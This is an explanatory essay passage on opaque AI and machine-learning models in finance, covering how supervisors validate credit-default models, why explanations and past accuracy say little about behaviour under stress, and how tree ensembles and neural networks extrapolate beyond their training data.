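# Opaque AI models in finance: what explanations can tell supervisors about behaviour under stress

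## Predictive models, supervisors and stress in finance

Banks, insurers and investment funds use predictive models to estimate things they cannot yet observe, such as whether a borrower will repay or how much a portfolio could lose in a week. A predictive model is a procedure, almost always a computer program, that takes in known facts and returns an estimate of something unknown. Some of these models are short formulas that a trained person can read. Others are opaque, meaning that a competent person cannot follow how the inputs lead to the output, because the model is too complex, its owner keeps it secret, or both. Many models that firms build with artificial intelligence (AI) are opaque.

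Financial supervisors, the public authorities that oversee the soundness of these firms, must assess both readable and opaque models. The hardest part is judging how a model will behave under stress, meaning a recession, a market crash or another situation in which losses rise sharply. The data behind the model may include no comparable period. Researchers have developed methods for explaining the outputs of opaque models, and supervisors increasingly ask firms to use them. It is much less clear how well these explanations show what a model will do in a crisis.

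### A model of loan default

A hypothetical bank wants to estimate how likely a mortgage borrower is to default, meaning to fall three months behind on payments within the next year. It has records of 100,000 past loans, which show each borrower's income, debts, missed payments and years in the current job, along with the local unemployment rate when the bank made the loan. These facts are the model's inputs. The bank also knows which 2,000 of the borrowers defaulted.

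The bank's analysts set aside 20,000 of the loans at random and fit the model to the other 80,000, which are the training data. Fitting means adjusting the numbers inside the model until its outputs match what those borrowers did as closely as possible. Logistic regression, the classic method for credit scoring, has only a few numbers to adjust. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant to get a score *z*, and converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1 with the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). A score of −3.5, for example, gives a probability of default of about 3%. Newer machine learning models can have thousands or millions of adjustable numbers. They can pick up combinations of inputs that a simple formula misses, for instance that heavy debt matters more for people who have just changed jobs. Having so many numbers also makes these models hard to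 follow.

A model with enough adjustable numbers can reproduce its training data almost perfectly, including its accidental patterns, and then predict badly for new borrowers. The analysts therefore kept 20,000 loans out of the training data. They use these loans to check whether the model gave higher probabilities of default to the borrowers who defaulted than to those who repaid. They also check whether the probabilities match the frequency of defaults, so that about 3 in every 100 borrowers with an output of 3% did default. This second check only works for groups, because a single borrower either defaults or does not, and neither outcome shows that 3% was wrong.

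The analysts drew the test loans from the same records as the training loans, and so from the same years. A good test result is therefore evidence only about new borrowers in conditions like those of that period.

### Where firms use such models

A bank uses a borrower's probability of default in several decisions. Suppose a model gives a 3% probability of default on a £200,000 loan, and the bank expects to lose a quarter of the loan if the borrower defaults. The expected loss is 0.03 × 0.25 × £200,000, or £1,500. The bank can use the probability to decide whether to lend, and the expected loss to set the interest rate. It also uses such estimates to set its provisions, the sums it deducts in its accounts for expected losses. To absorb losses that are worse than expected, the bank needs capital, broadly the shareholders' money that takes the loss before depositors do. Some large banks have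 permission to calculate part of their capital requirement from their own default models. If the probability is too low, a bank may therefore charge too little interest, make too small a provision and hold too little capital.

Insurers similarly use models to predict claims and set premiums, and trading firms use them to forecast prices and estimate how much a position could lose. These uses predate AI, though *Regulating AI in the financial sector* (Crisanto, Leuterio and colleagues, 2024) notes that broad definitions of AI may include basic statistical models that the industry has used for many years. The paper reports growing use of AI to score borrowers, value collateral and predict insurance risks from unstructured information such as text. The Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning to calculate regulatory capital for credit risk, according to *Managing explanations*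 (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements.

The newest official figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the fourth survey on the subject by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers and markets. The survey, published on 26 October 2026, drew responses from 196 firms, 105 of which completed the full questionnaire. According to a summary by the technology news site DIGIT, *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of the responding firms were using AI, up from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The regulators warned that the surveys differed in scope and in who answered, so these figures give only a rough measure of the rise.

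The 86% figure is weak evidence about the use of AI in lending or capital decisions, because it counts a firm that uses AI only to summarise documents the same as one that uses it to price every loan. Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, made up 56% of the AI systems firms reported. Operations and IT was the largest area of use, with about 31% of systems. Firms seem more careful about using AI in decisions that move money. Among those that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps), but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents within a year for tasks such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving outcomes for customers. However, a model that gives a loan officer a probability of default is not an agent, so firms could use few agents in these decisions and still use predictive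 models widely.

DIGIT reports that third parties provided 39% of the AI systems in the survey, and 53% of those that firms classed as highly material, up from 35% two years earlier. A bank that buys a model may know less about how it works than a bank that built one, and 34% of respondents said limited transparency into external systems constrained their use of them.

The global picture is broadly similar. Cambridge Judge Business School's *2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* puts adoption of classical machine learning, which includes most default models, at 75%, and of generative AI at 71%. Supervisors are further behind. Of the 130 regulatory authorities in the study, 48% were still exploring AI for their own use or had not engaged with it at all.

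### Supervisors, model risk and stress tests

A prudential supervisor is a public authority that works to ensure banks and insurers can absorb losses and keep their promises to depositors and policyholders. In the United Kingdom this is the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England. Its staff examine a firm's accounts, risks and controls, question its managers, and can require it to hold more capital. They do not run the firm, and they cannot rebuild every model it owns. According to Crisanto and colleagues, supervisors want assurance that a firm understands the risks it is taking and can control them. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, told Parliament's Treasury Committee in her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) that the PRA had made AI adoption one of its supervisory priorities for the year. She added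 that firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would threaten the financial system, but that the risks were likely to grow, "potentially rapidly".

Model risk is the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or used for a purpose it does not suit. Firms try to limit it through model risk management, their rules for building, checking, approving, monitoring and withdrawing models. The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* defines a model broadly, as any quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical techniques to turn input data into output. The PRA expects each bank to keep an inventory of its models and sort them into tiers by risk, so that a model behind billions of pounds of mortgages gets more scrutiny than one that forecasts demand for cash machines. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues compared guidelines from Canada, Japan, the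 United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States and found much the same elements in all of them, from the board's responsibility to the monitoring of models in use. The US agencies have since replaced the 2011 text used in that comparison. According to DIGIT, 94% of the firms that completed the British survey had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring or periodic reviews of their systems.

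Validation is the part of model risk management closest to the supervisor's own work. It is a check that a model is sound and fit for its use, and it must be done by people who did not build the model. For the default model, validators would ask whether the 100,000 old loans resemble the loans the bank makes now, repeat the tests on held-out data, and compare predicted defaults with those that have occurred since. They would also ask whether the model is conceptually sound, meaning that there is a good reason for it to work. With a short formula, they can check each weight to see, for example, whether more debt raises the probability of default, as it should. With an opaque model, they can still count its errors, but conceptual soundness is much harder to judge. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues therefore expect complex AI models to have difficulty meeting guidelines that regulators may not have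 written with such models in mind.

A supervisory stress test estimates a firm's losses and remaining capital in a severe hypothetical scenario, such as two years in which unemployment doubles and house prices fall by a quarter. The authority specifies the scenario, and the firm, the authority or both make the estimates. The purpose is to find out whether the firm could survive such conditions and keep lending, not to forecast them. The loss estimates come from models, often the firm's own, so a weak firm can pass if those models go wrong in the conditions the scenario describes.

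The phrase "AI stress test" can mislead on this point. The Treasury Committee had asked for AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks that AI might cause. Breeden agreed that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable, and said the Bank was working through scenarios for how AI investment and adoption could affect the economy and core financial markets. In those scenarios AI is a source of the shock, whereas finding out how a bank's default model would behave in a recession unrelated to AI requires testing the model itself.

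### Three questions about one loan

Supervisors have practical reasons for wanting explanations. The Swiss supervisor FINMA, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report, worries that nobody can critically assess results that nobody can understand, explain or reproduce. The International Association of Insurance Supervisors fears that an insurer could underprice risks for some time without noticing. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues themselves doubt that a supervisor would trust a model whose results make no sense to anyone. These are reasonable concerns, but the demand that a firm "explain" its model runs together three questions:

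1. Why did the model give this output?
2. What would it output in a state not yet seen?
3. Would that output be right?

Suppose the invented bank has replaced its formula with an ensemble of decision trees. A decision tree sorts loans by a series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether local unemployment is above 6.5%, and an ensemble combines the results of hundreds of trees. Local unemployment ranged from 3% to 7% in the years covered by the training data. A borrower applies for a £200,000 loan in a town with 5% unemployment, and the model estimates a 3% probability of default.

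To explain the 3% prediction, a method might start from the average borrower's 2% and divide the difference among the inputs. Heavy debt adds 1.2 percentage points, a missed card payment adds 0.5, a long spell in the same job subtracts 0.4, and the healthy local job market subtracts 0.3. If this account is entirely accurate, the loan officer can discuss it with the borrower, and a validator can see that each input moves the prediction in a sensible direction.

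Now suppose a recession raises local unemployment to 11%. The explanation records how unemployment of 5% affected this output, but it doesn't show what 11% would do. An analyst who has access to the model and thinks to try 11% can find out without the explanation, by changing that one input and running the model again. The new output is 4%. It would also be 4% at 7% or 20% unemployment, because the highest unemployment cut-off in any of the trees is 6.5%, and the model treats all rates above that alike.

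Whether 4% is right depends on how many of these borrowers would actually default. If 12 of every 100 similar borrowers would default in such a recession, and the bank has 10,000 loans of this kind, the model's output implies losses of £20 million when the true figure is £60 million. Even a perfect explanation and a flawless rerun by the analyst would not reveal the missing £40 million. To suspect the gap beforehand, the bank or its supervisor would need evidence from outside the model and its training data, perhaps records of an earlier recession or the experience of a country where unemployment reached 11%.

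The original formula would have had the same problem. Anyone can calculate by hand what a logistic regression predicts at 11% unemployment, and the result may well be above 4%, but the weight on unemployment still comes from years when the rate never exceeded 7%. A correct prediction also does not show why the model made it, since a model can reach 12% through a coincidence in the data that will not hold next time. However, the reasons for a model's predictions are partly related to how it will behave under stress. If the explanation had shown that the model did not use unemployment, a supervisor would have had good reason to worry about its performance in a recession before anyone ran a test.

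## What it means for a model to be opaque

A model can be opaque even when every part of it can be inspected. Suppose the hypothetical bank's ensemble has 500 decision trees, each of which puts a loan through six yes-or-no tests. The model then runs 3,000 tests to estimate one probability of default. The bank's analysts can print out every test, and each is easy to understand on its own. But nobody can read through all 3,000 and see why the result is 3% rather than 5%.

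A model is opaque if a competent person cannot follow it, so a logistic regression is not opaque just because a customer has never studied statistics. People usually attribute opacity to a model's complexity, a supplier's secrecy, automatic updates or randomness. These need different remedies, often from different people, and not all of them make a model opaque in the strict sense.

### Complexity

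Deep neural networks pass data through many layers of simple calculations. They often have more parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, than data points, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give as one reason such models are hard to explain. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, which would take a person about 5,500 years to read at one per second.

How opaque a model is depends on how its inputs interact as well as on how many parameters it has. A logistic regression with 200 inputs has too many weights for anyone to remember, but a validator can check them one at a time, because each input moves the score by the same amount whatever the others are. In the tree ensemble, the effect of a missed payment may depend on the borrower's debts, years in the job and local unemployment, so a validator who looks at a single test learns very little about what the model does.

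Disclosure does not reduce the opacity that comes from a model's complexity. The bank can remove this opacity only by using a simpler model, though researchers may reduce it by finding better ways to describe what complex models do. A supervisor can do neither for the bank, but it can refuse permission to use the model for a particular purpose, such as calculating capital requirements.

### Secrecy

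A bank that buys a model may receive its outputs but not its formula, parameters or training data. Suppliers have commercial reasons to withhold these details, since a rival could copy a model whose details were public. The bank could end the secrecy by making disclosure a condition of the purchase, but a small bank dealing with a large technology company may not have the bargaining power to insist. Public authorities can also press suppliers to disclose more. The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, for example, includes a form for documenting their models.

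Pérez-Cruz and colleagues found that financial authorities disagree about what a bank should do if it cannot get the details of a third-party model. In guidance issued in 2011 and since replaced, US agencies accepted that banks might have to rely more on sensitivity analysis (changing an input to see how the output moves) and on comparisons with other models or data. Japan's Financial Services Agency accepts that validators may have to work with the best information available. The Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates is much stricter, and says a firm must not treat a third-party model as fit for purpose unless it fully understands the model. Taken literally, that would rule out a great many models, including most large language models that banks buy.

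In the Bank of England's 2024 survey of 118 firms, 46% of those using or planning to use AI said they only partly understood the AI technologies they used, while 34% claimed complete understanding. The Bank attributed the gaps in understanding largely to third-party models, which firms understood less well than models they had developed themselves. Third parties supplied 64% of the AI applications in risk and compliance, where a supervisor might most want a firm to understand the models it uses.

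These answers depend on what each firm meant by "understanding". Gradient boosting was the most common type of model in the survey, with 32% of applications. It usually combines many decision trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it. A firm that claims complete understanding of such a model probably means that it knows how the method works and what data went in, and is unlikely to mean that anyone can trace how the model reached a particular output. The 34% figure may therefore overstate how many firms have models that are not opaque.

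Suppliers' share of AI systems was 33% in 2024, according to DIGIT, and 39% in the 2026 survey, which suggests that firms have become more dependent on them. The survey's figure for limited transparency covers barriers to using external systems, not how well firms understand the AI they already have, so it cannot show whether understanding has improved. But if third-party models were the main reason for partial understanding in 2024, their growing use gives little reason to expect improvement.

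### Automatic updates and randomness

Some models update themselves as new data arrive. If the bank's ensemble refits itself every night, the validators may approve Monday's version and find that by Friday the highest unemployment cut-off has moved from 6.5% to 6.8%. Some authorities require firms to follow a set process when they change a model, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a change in an AI model. Each nightly refit could count as a new model, or as part of the normal operation of a single model.

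The bank can solve this by freezing the model and releasing a new version only after validators have checked it. If it bought the model, it needs the supplier to agree to keep the old version running. But a model that never updates will gradually fall behind changes in the bank's customers and the economy. Self-updating models seem to have been rare in 2024, when 2% of the AI applications in the Bank's survey used dynamic models to make automated decisions. That figure may exclude models that update themselves but only advise a human decision-maker.

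Randomness can enter when a model is running. Language models, for example, choose each word partly by chance, so they can answer the same question differently. Randomness can also enter during training, because many training methods use random numbers, for instance to choose which loans each tree learns from. The developer picks an arbitrary starting number, or seed, to generate them. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews 80 papers on arbitrary differences between models that perform about equally well. Such models can give conflicting predictions for the same person, and they often produce conflicting feature attributions, the shares of a prediction that an explanation assigns to each input. So the bank might train its ensemble again with a new seed, get equally good test results, and find that a borrower's predicted probability of default has gone from 3%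 to 5%.

Whoever runs a model can usually remove the first kind of randomness by fixing or recording the random numbers. If the model runs on a supplier's computers, the supplier may be the only one able to do this. Fixing the seed during training makes the result repeatable, but the bank still has only one of the many models that training could have produced. To find out how much the seed matters, the bank's developers have to train several models with different seeds and compare them. Ganesh and colleagues warn that this can be expensive for large models. They also warn that choosing the model with the best results can backfire, because those results may reflect quirks of the test data.

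Neither updating nor randomness makes a model opaque by itself. Anyone with access to a logistic regression with five inputs can still read it if it refits every night. An insurer might check every claim above £10,000 and one in twenty smaller claims at random. Its staff could understand that rule, even though they could not predict which smaller claims it would select. Updates and randomness are a bigger problem in models that are already complex or secret, because an outsider cannot easily tell whether a new output comes from a new input, a new version or chance.

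### Interpretability and explainability

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues define interpretability as the extent to which a person can understand a model's inner workings, and explainability as the extent to which someone can explain its output to a person. On these definitions, a model can be explainable without being interpretable, though every interpretable model is explainable. For example, the bank can tell a borrower that heavy debt added 1.2 percentage points to the estimate, even though nobody can follow the 3,000 tests that produced it.

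The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses these terms in roughly the opposite way. As Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note, NIST uses "explainability" for how a system made a decision, and "interpretability" for why it did so and what the decision means to the user. US financial regulators have defined explainability as "how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs", and the PRA's definition is about understanding a model's workings in non-technical terms. Both definitions seem closer to what Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call interpretability. A bank that promises an "explainable" model could therefore satisfy one authority with a list of influential inputs, but not another that expects an account of how the model works.

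Pérez-Cruz and colleagues distinguish between understanding how a model works and having an explanation of one output. This distinction is more useful for judging behaviour under stress, because someone who understands the model's workings can often tell what it will do with new inputs, while someone who has only the explanation may know nothing about the next output.

Both properties are matters of degree. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues expect a supervisor who asks whether a model is explainable to reach an answer like "yes, to a certain extent", with the acceptable extent depending on the context and on who is asking. A borrower may only want to know what to change before applying again, while a validator needs to know how the model treats thousands of borrowers, including kinds the bank has not lent to yet.

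Human memory limits how much of a model a person can follow. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite research suggesting that people can understand only about seven rules or nodes, a node being a point where a tree makes a test. A tree with three levels of tests has at most seven nodes (1 + 2 + 4), while the bank's ensemble, with six levels in each of its 500 trees, can have up to 31,500. The figure of seven makes more sense as a limit on what a person can hold in mind at one time. It cannot be a strict boundary between readable and opaque models, since accountants apply tax rules that run to hundreds of pages by breaking them into parts and writing down intermediate results to return to later. The limit on memory is why a long list of independent weights is easier to check than a shorter set of tests that all affect one another.

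### Hard cases

Some language models are opaque even though anyone can download them and inspect their billions of parameters. Publication removes much of the secrecy, though developers often keep the training data and methods to themselves. But the models are still complex, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues say it is hard to assess their future behaviour or establish what they can and cannot do.

Suppose a supplier sells a bank a credit-scoring model but keeps its formula, a logistic regression with five inputs, secret. The model is opaque to the bank but clear to the supplier's staff, so opacity due to secrecy depends on who is looking. The bank may also be able to work out the formula from the model's outputs. If it submits a test borrower and gets a 3% probability of default, it can reverse the logistic formula to get the score, *z* = ln(0.03/0.97), or about −3.48. If it then raises the borrower's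 debt by one unit and gets 4%, the score is about −3.18, so the weight on debt is about 0.30. Six queries, one for the starting point and one for each input, are enough to recover the whole formula, provided that the bank knows what kind of formula it is and the supplier does not round the outputs too much. A secret neural network could not be recovered this simply.

A short decision tree can also be puzzling if its inputs are unfamiliar. Its first test might be whether "index B7" is above 0.4. If B7 is an ordinary measurement with an unhelpful name, such as the share of a borrower's credit limit in use, a line of documentation solves the problem. But B7 may be the output of a neural network that processes the borrower's bank statements. The tree is then the last, readable step of an opaque model, and a validator who examines only the tree has missed most of the model. Whether a model is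 opaque therefore depends partly on whether the steps that produce its inputs are counted as part of it.

The last case is the bank's original formula. Suppose it gives a 6% probability of default in the recession with 11% unemployment, when the true figure is 12%. The bank would then expect only half the losses it was going to suffer. The formula is wrong, even though it is not opaque and its output in the crisis surprises no one.

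### Opacity, unpredictability and unreliability

That example shows why opacity is different from unreliability and unpredictability. A model is unreliable if its outputs tend to be wrong too often, or by too much, for their purpose. It is unpredictable if people cannot tell in advance what it will output for a given input. A supervisor might reasonably worry about all three, but evidence that a model has one of these problems does not establish whether it has the others.

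Opaque models can be predictable. Nobody can follow the bank's ensemble from start to finish, but a short computer program can list every unemployment cut-off in its trees. Anyone who sees that list can predict that once unemployment is above the highest cut-off, a further rise will not change the output. By contrast, the insurer's rule for checking claims is easy to read, but its result for any small claim is unpredictable.

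Opacity makes prediction harder when a supervisor wants to know how a model behaves across a range of conditions. Running the model gives the output for only one set of inputs at a time. With 20 inputs that can each take ten values, there are 10²⁰ combinations, and a computer that tried a million per second would need about three million years to try them all. A readable formula lets people draw conclusions about all of them at once, for instance that higher unemployment always raises the output.

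Opaque models can also be reliable. NIST lists explainability and interpretability as characteristics of trustworthy AI separately from accuracy, reliability and robustness. Capital rules require a bank's estimates to be "plausible and intuitive", but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that, according to the Dutch central bank and markets authority, AI models sometimes produce counterintuitive estimates of credit exposure that are better than those of traditional models. A bank that rejected every result its staff found odd would lose some of its most accurate ones. However, a model can only have proved more accurate in conditions that have already occurred.

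Even so, an unreliable model is harder to catch in time when it is opaque. If the old formula had given debt a negative weight, so that borrowing more made default look less likely, a validator would probably have noticed within minutes. If the same mistake were spread across hundreds of decision trees and affected only borrowers who had recently changed jobs, it could go unnoticed until those borrowers stopped paying.

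## Why past accuracy does not settle behaviour in new conditions

When nobody can follow how a model works, its record becomes the main evidence in its favour. A bank can show its supervisor that the model's predictions matched actual defaults year after year, including on loans that played no part in training. This is useful evidence, because it rules out models that fail even in ordinary conditions. But it does not settle how the model will behave in a crisis, for reasons that form a short argument:

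1. Training and test data limit what a model can do only in the conditions that the data cover.
2. Many different models fit equally well in those conditions.
3. A crisis lies partly outside them.
4. A model's accuracy on past data therefore leaves its behaviour in a crisis open.

Some of the models that fit past data will also predict correctly in a crisis, but past accuracy does not show which ones. It therefore leaves open whether a given model will fail.

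### Two models with the same record

Suppose a lender has £1 billion of small-business loans and expects to lose half of any loan that defaults. All its records come from years when unemployment was between 3.5% and 5.5%. In those years the log-odds of default, the score *z* in the logistic formula, followed a straight line: *z* = −4.5 + 0.3 × unemployment. At 5% unemployment, *z* was −3 and the probability of default was 4.7%.

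Model A is a logistic regression that reproduces this line and extends it to higher unemployment. Model B is an ensemble of decision trees that follows the line in small steps up to 5.5% unemployment. Above that, its predictions stay flat because the trees have no cut-offs there.

| Unemployment | Predicted defaults, A | Predicted defaults, B | Expected loss, A | Expected loss, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
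| 3.5% | 3.1% | 3.1% | £15 million | £15 million |
| 4.5% | 4.1% | 4.1% | £21 million | £21 million |
| 5.5% | 5.5% | 5.5% | £27 million | £27 million |
| 7% | 8.3% | 5.5% | £42 million | £27 million |
| 10% | 18.2% | 5.5% | £91 million | £27 million |

The lender cannot choose between these models by testing them on its own records. If each of B's steps covers a tenth of a point of unemployment, its predictions differ from A's by less than 0.1 percentage points anywhere in the range. With 20,000 test loans, the default rate would typically vary by about 0.14 points by chance. A much bigger test might detect the steps, but it would still contain no loans at 10% unemployment, where the models' loss estimates differ by £64 million.

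Model A may not be the right one. The default rate at 10% unemployment might be 12%, or it might be 25% if firms that can survive a mild downturn run out of savings in a long one.

A real version of model B would also use inputs such as missed payments, so its predictions would rise as borrowers fell behind. This would be of limited help, because the lender needs the loss estimate before borrowers start missing payments, and a supervisory stress test usually specifies unemployment and house prices, not individual borrowers' missed payments.

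### Millions of loans, one or two recessions

Even a lender with millions of loans, rather than 20,000, may have data from very few economic conditions. A British lender with records from 2005 to 2025 could have ten million loans but only two deep recessions in its data, those of 2008–09 and 2020, or just one if its usable records start in 2010. For estimating how defaults respond to the state of the economy, each recession is closer to one observation than to a million, because all the borrowers went through it together.

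A standard formula from survey statistics shows roughly how much correlation between loans reduces the information they provide. If the outcomes of any two loans in the same year have a correlation of ρ, then *n* loans from that year estimate the average default rate only as precisely as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent loans would. With a ρ of just 0.01, a million loans are equivalent to about 100 independent ones. So are ten million, because the figure can never exceed 1/ρ. The extra loans help a model tell risky borrowers from safe ones within a year, but they hardly improve its estimate of how the overall default rate moves with the economy.

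A model can learn a little about recessions from differences between places. A lender may have loans from towns where unemployment was 10% even in a good year. But a worker who loses a job in such a town may find another in a nearby town, and a struggling shop may find a buyer from elsewhere. Both are much harder when unemployment is 10% across the whole country. A model that learns about recessions from poor towns will be wrong to the extent that local and national unemployment differ in these ways.

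### What can change

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training data and the data it is used on. In the simplest kind, often called covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the outcome does not. For example, unemployment might rise from 5% to 10% while the straight-line relation in the lender's data still holds. Model A then predicts the right default rate and model B does not. Changed inputs are most dangerous when the model has to extrapolate, which means predicting for inputs outside the range of its training data. If the lender's data had included many loans from years with 10% unemployment, both models could have learned the default rate at that level.

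The relation between inputs and outcomes can also change, which is often called concept drift. Suppose unemployment stays at 5% but interest rates jump, and all the lender's data come from years of low rates. If the jump moves the constant in the formula from −4.5 to −3.7, the default rate rises from 4.7% to 10%, but both models still predict 4.7%. Every input is within its usual range and the models agree with each other, so the lender sees nothing unusual until the losses arrive. If interest rates had been an input to the models, the same event would have counted as a change in inputs rather than a change in the relation. A lender can therefore make some of these changes visible in its inputs by measuring more things, although it would still need data from years of high rates to learn their effect.

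Finally, using a model can change the outcomes it predicts. Suppose the lender uses its model to decide which overdrafts to renew. In a downturn the model's estimate for a group of shops rises from 4% to 8%, the lender withdraws their overdrafts, and 15% of them fail because they cannot pay their suppliers. Past data would not have revealed this effect if the lender had always renewed such overdrafts. Conversely, if a high estimate leads the lender to offer easier terms and the shop survives, the model appears to have overestimated the risk, even though it may have been right about what would have happened without help. The training data also does not show whether rejected applicants would have repaid, because the lender never finds out.

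### How trees and neural networks extrapolate

Decision trees cannot continue a trend, as model B shows. A tree typically predicts the average outcome of the training loans it sorts into the same group, so its prediction can never exceed the highest group average.

*TabularMath* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how various models perform beyond the range of their training data. It used 114 tables of numbers produced by known calculations, such as a price after a discount and tax. In the harder version of the test, the rows with the largest answers were kept for testing, so nearly every correct answer was higher than any in the training data. On the 100 tables based on school-level problems, the four tree ensembles typically had larger errors than a rule that always gave the largest answer in the training data.

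TabPFN v2.5, a neural network trained in advance on many other tables, was the best of the nine methods designed for tables. It followed the trend beyond the training range fairly well, with a median R² (a measure of fit on which 1 is perfect) of 0.76, compared with 0.999 within the range. However, it got only 7.8% of answers exactly right beyond the range, compared with 39.5% within it. Increasing the tables from 128 rows to 2,048 raised that share by 22.5 percentage points within the range but by only 0.4 points beyond it. Exact answers are a stricter standard than a lender needs, but this difference supports the argument's first premise, that more data of the same kind mostly improve a model where it already has data. *From Tables to Time* (2025) found a similar weakness in an earlier version of TabPFN used for forecasting. The forecasts stayed within or close to the range of past values,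 which the paper attributes to the network's advance training on tasks whose answers mostly lay inside the range of the examples.

Many ordinary neural networks behave more like model A. A common building block, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. The output of a network of these units is made of straight pieces joined together, and the outermost pieces continue forever. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proved that the predictions of a two-layer ReLU network quickly approach a straight line in any direction away from the training data.

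In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained three small networks to reproduce *y* = *x*² for *x* between −3 and 3. All three did so almost perfectly, but their behaviour outside that range depended heavily on the type of unit. A ReLU network continues at roughly the slope it had at the edge, which gives about 27 at *x* = 6 instead of 36. A network of sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, flattened out at around 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A network of GELU units, a smoother relative of ReLU common in language models, also eventually followed straight lines, and at *x* = 200 it gave about 1,100 instead of 40,000.

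A default model usually passes the network's result through the logistic formula, so the log-odds continue in a straight line. The slope depends heavily on the loans at the edge of the data, which may be few. If the few loans made at 5.4% unemployment happened to do well, the line could slope downwards, and the predicted default rate would fall as a recession got worse.

Some networks' predictions level off instead. Rocha and colleagues discuss earlier experiments in which the predictions of networks with many inputs drifted towards a constant as the inputs became less familiar. This constant was close to the best single guess for the training data, which for a lender would be roughly the average default rate in good years. They consider this more dangerous in some respects than a prediction that becomes extreme, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible number. That seems right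 for banking, where a forecast that 4% of borrowers will default might not prompt the questions that a forecast of 60% would.

### Underspecification

Models A and B come from different families, so their divergence is not very surprising. But models from the same family can also diverge, even when they are trained on the same data in the same way. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) is the classic study of this problem. A training process is underspecified if it could produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source but behave differently elsewhere.

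D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and *D* is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early case counts can be used to estimate the growth rate, but not β and *D* separately. A β of 0.3 with 10 infectious days gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does a β of 0.7 with 2 infectious days. In the standard epidemic model, 30% of the population is infected at the peak of the first epidemic and less than 5% at the peak of the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to simulated early cases, the forecast depended on the arbitrary value of *D* from which the fitting started. Some forecasts matched the early data equally well but had peaks that differed by orders of magnitude.

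They then ran the same kind of experiment on large neural networks. They trained a model several times, changing only an arbitrary detail, usually the random seed. They checked that all the versions did about equally well on ordinary held-out data, then tested them in altered conditions. They call these tests "stress tests", but the tests are unrelated to a financial supervisor's stress tests.

In one experiment, researchers trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seeds. On ordinary photographs, the classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times as much. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on altered ones. A larger type of model did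 much better on pixelated images, averaging 55.5%, but its accuracy still varied far more from seed to seed than on ordinary images.

The medical experiments are closer to credit scoring, because the models estimated the probability that something bad would happen or was already present. Ten models were used to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. For the four types of camera in the training data, two of these models gave probabilities that matched the actual frequency of disease about equally well. For a fifth type, the two models' results differed markedly. Another 15 models, trained on the records of 703,782 hospital patients, predicted kidney injury. When the researchers changed the recorded time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis, the models did worse and their results varied more. These changes altered the decisions of two versions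 that differed only in their random seeds, but mostly for different patients.

Readable models can have the same problem. The team built 1,000 linear models to predict eye pressure from genetic data. Many genetic variants occur together, so one can stand in for another, and each model used a different selection. The models performed similarly on British participants, but their performance on other participants varied much more, and their rankings on the two groups were only weakly correlated (0.135). A lender faces a similar choice if unemployment and business closures rose and fell together throughout its records. It could use either to predict defaults, but its test results would not show which would still predict them well if the two stopped moving together.

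These experiments strongly support the second premise, that many models fit equally well, although none used financial data. Identically trained models failed in different ways, so chance in training must have decided part of their behaviour. Misleading training data alone should have made them all fail in the same way. D'Amour and colleagues say their method understates the problem, because developers make many other arbitrary choices besides the seed. Model B shows how large the understatement can be. If the lender retrained it with 100 different seeds, every version would give flat predictions above 5.5% unemployment. The versions would agree almost perfectly, and the lender might take that as a sign that the prediction was reliable.

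Good past accuracy is still some evidence of accuracy in new conditions. In image-recognition research cited by the paper, larger models trained on more data tended to do better on both ordinary and altered images. A supervisor therefore has reason to prefer a model with a good record to one with a poor record, but much less reason to prefer one model over another when their records are almost the same.

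### Rashomon sets in credit scoring

All the models that perform about equally well on the same data form a Rashomon set. The statistician Leo Breiman took the name from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a killing. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines the set as every model *f* in a chosen family for which *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + ε. Here *L* is the error on the data, sometimes with a penalty for complexity, *f*\* is the best model in the family, and ε is a small tolerance, typically equivalent to a loss of 1–3% in accuracy. The choice of family matters a great deal, because if the lender considers only logistic regressions, model B is not in the set, and the lender may never notice that it fits the data about equally well.

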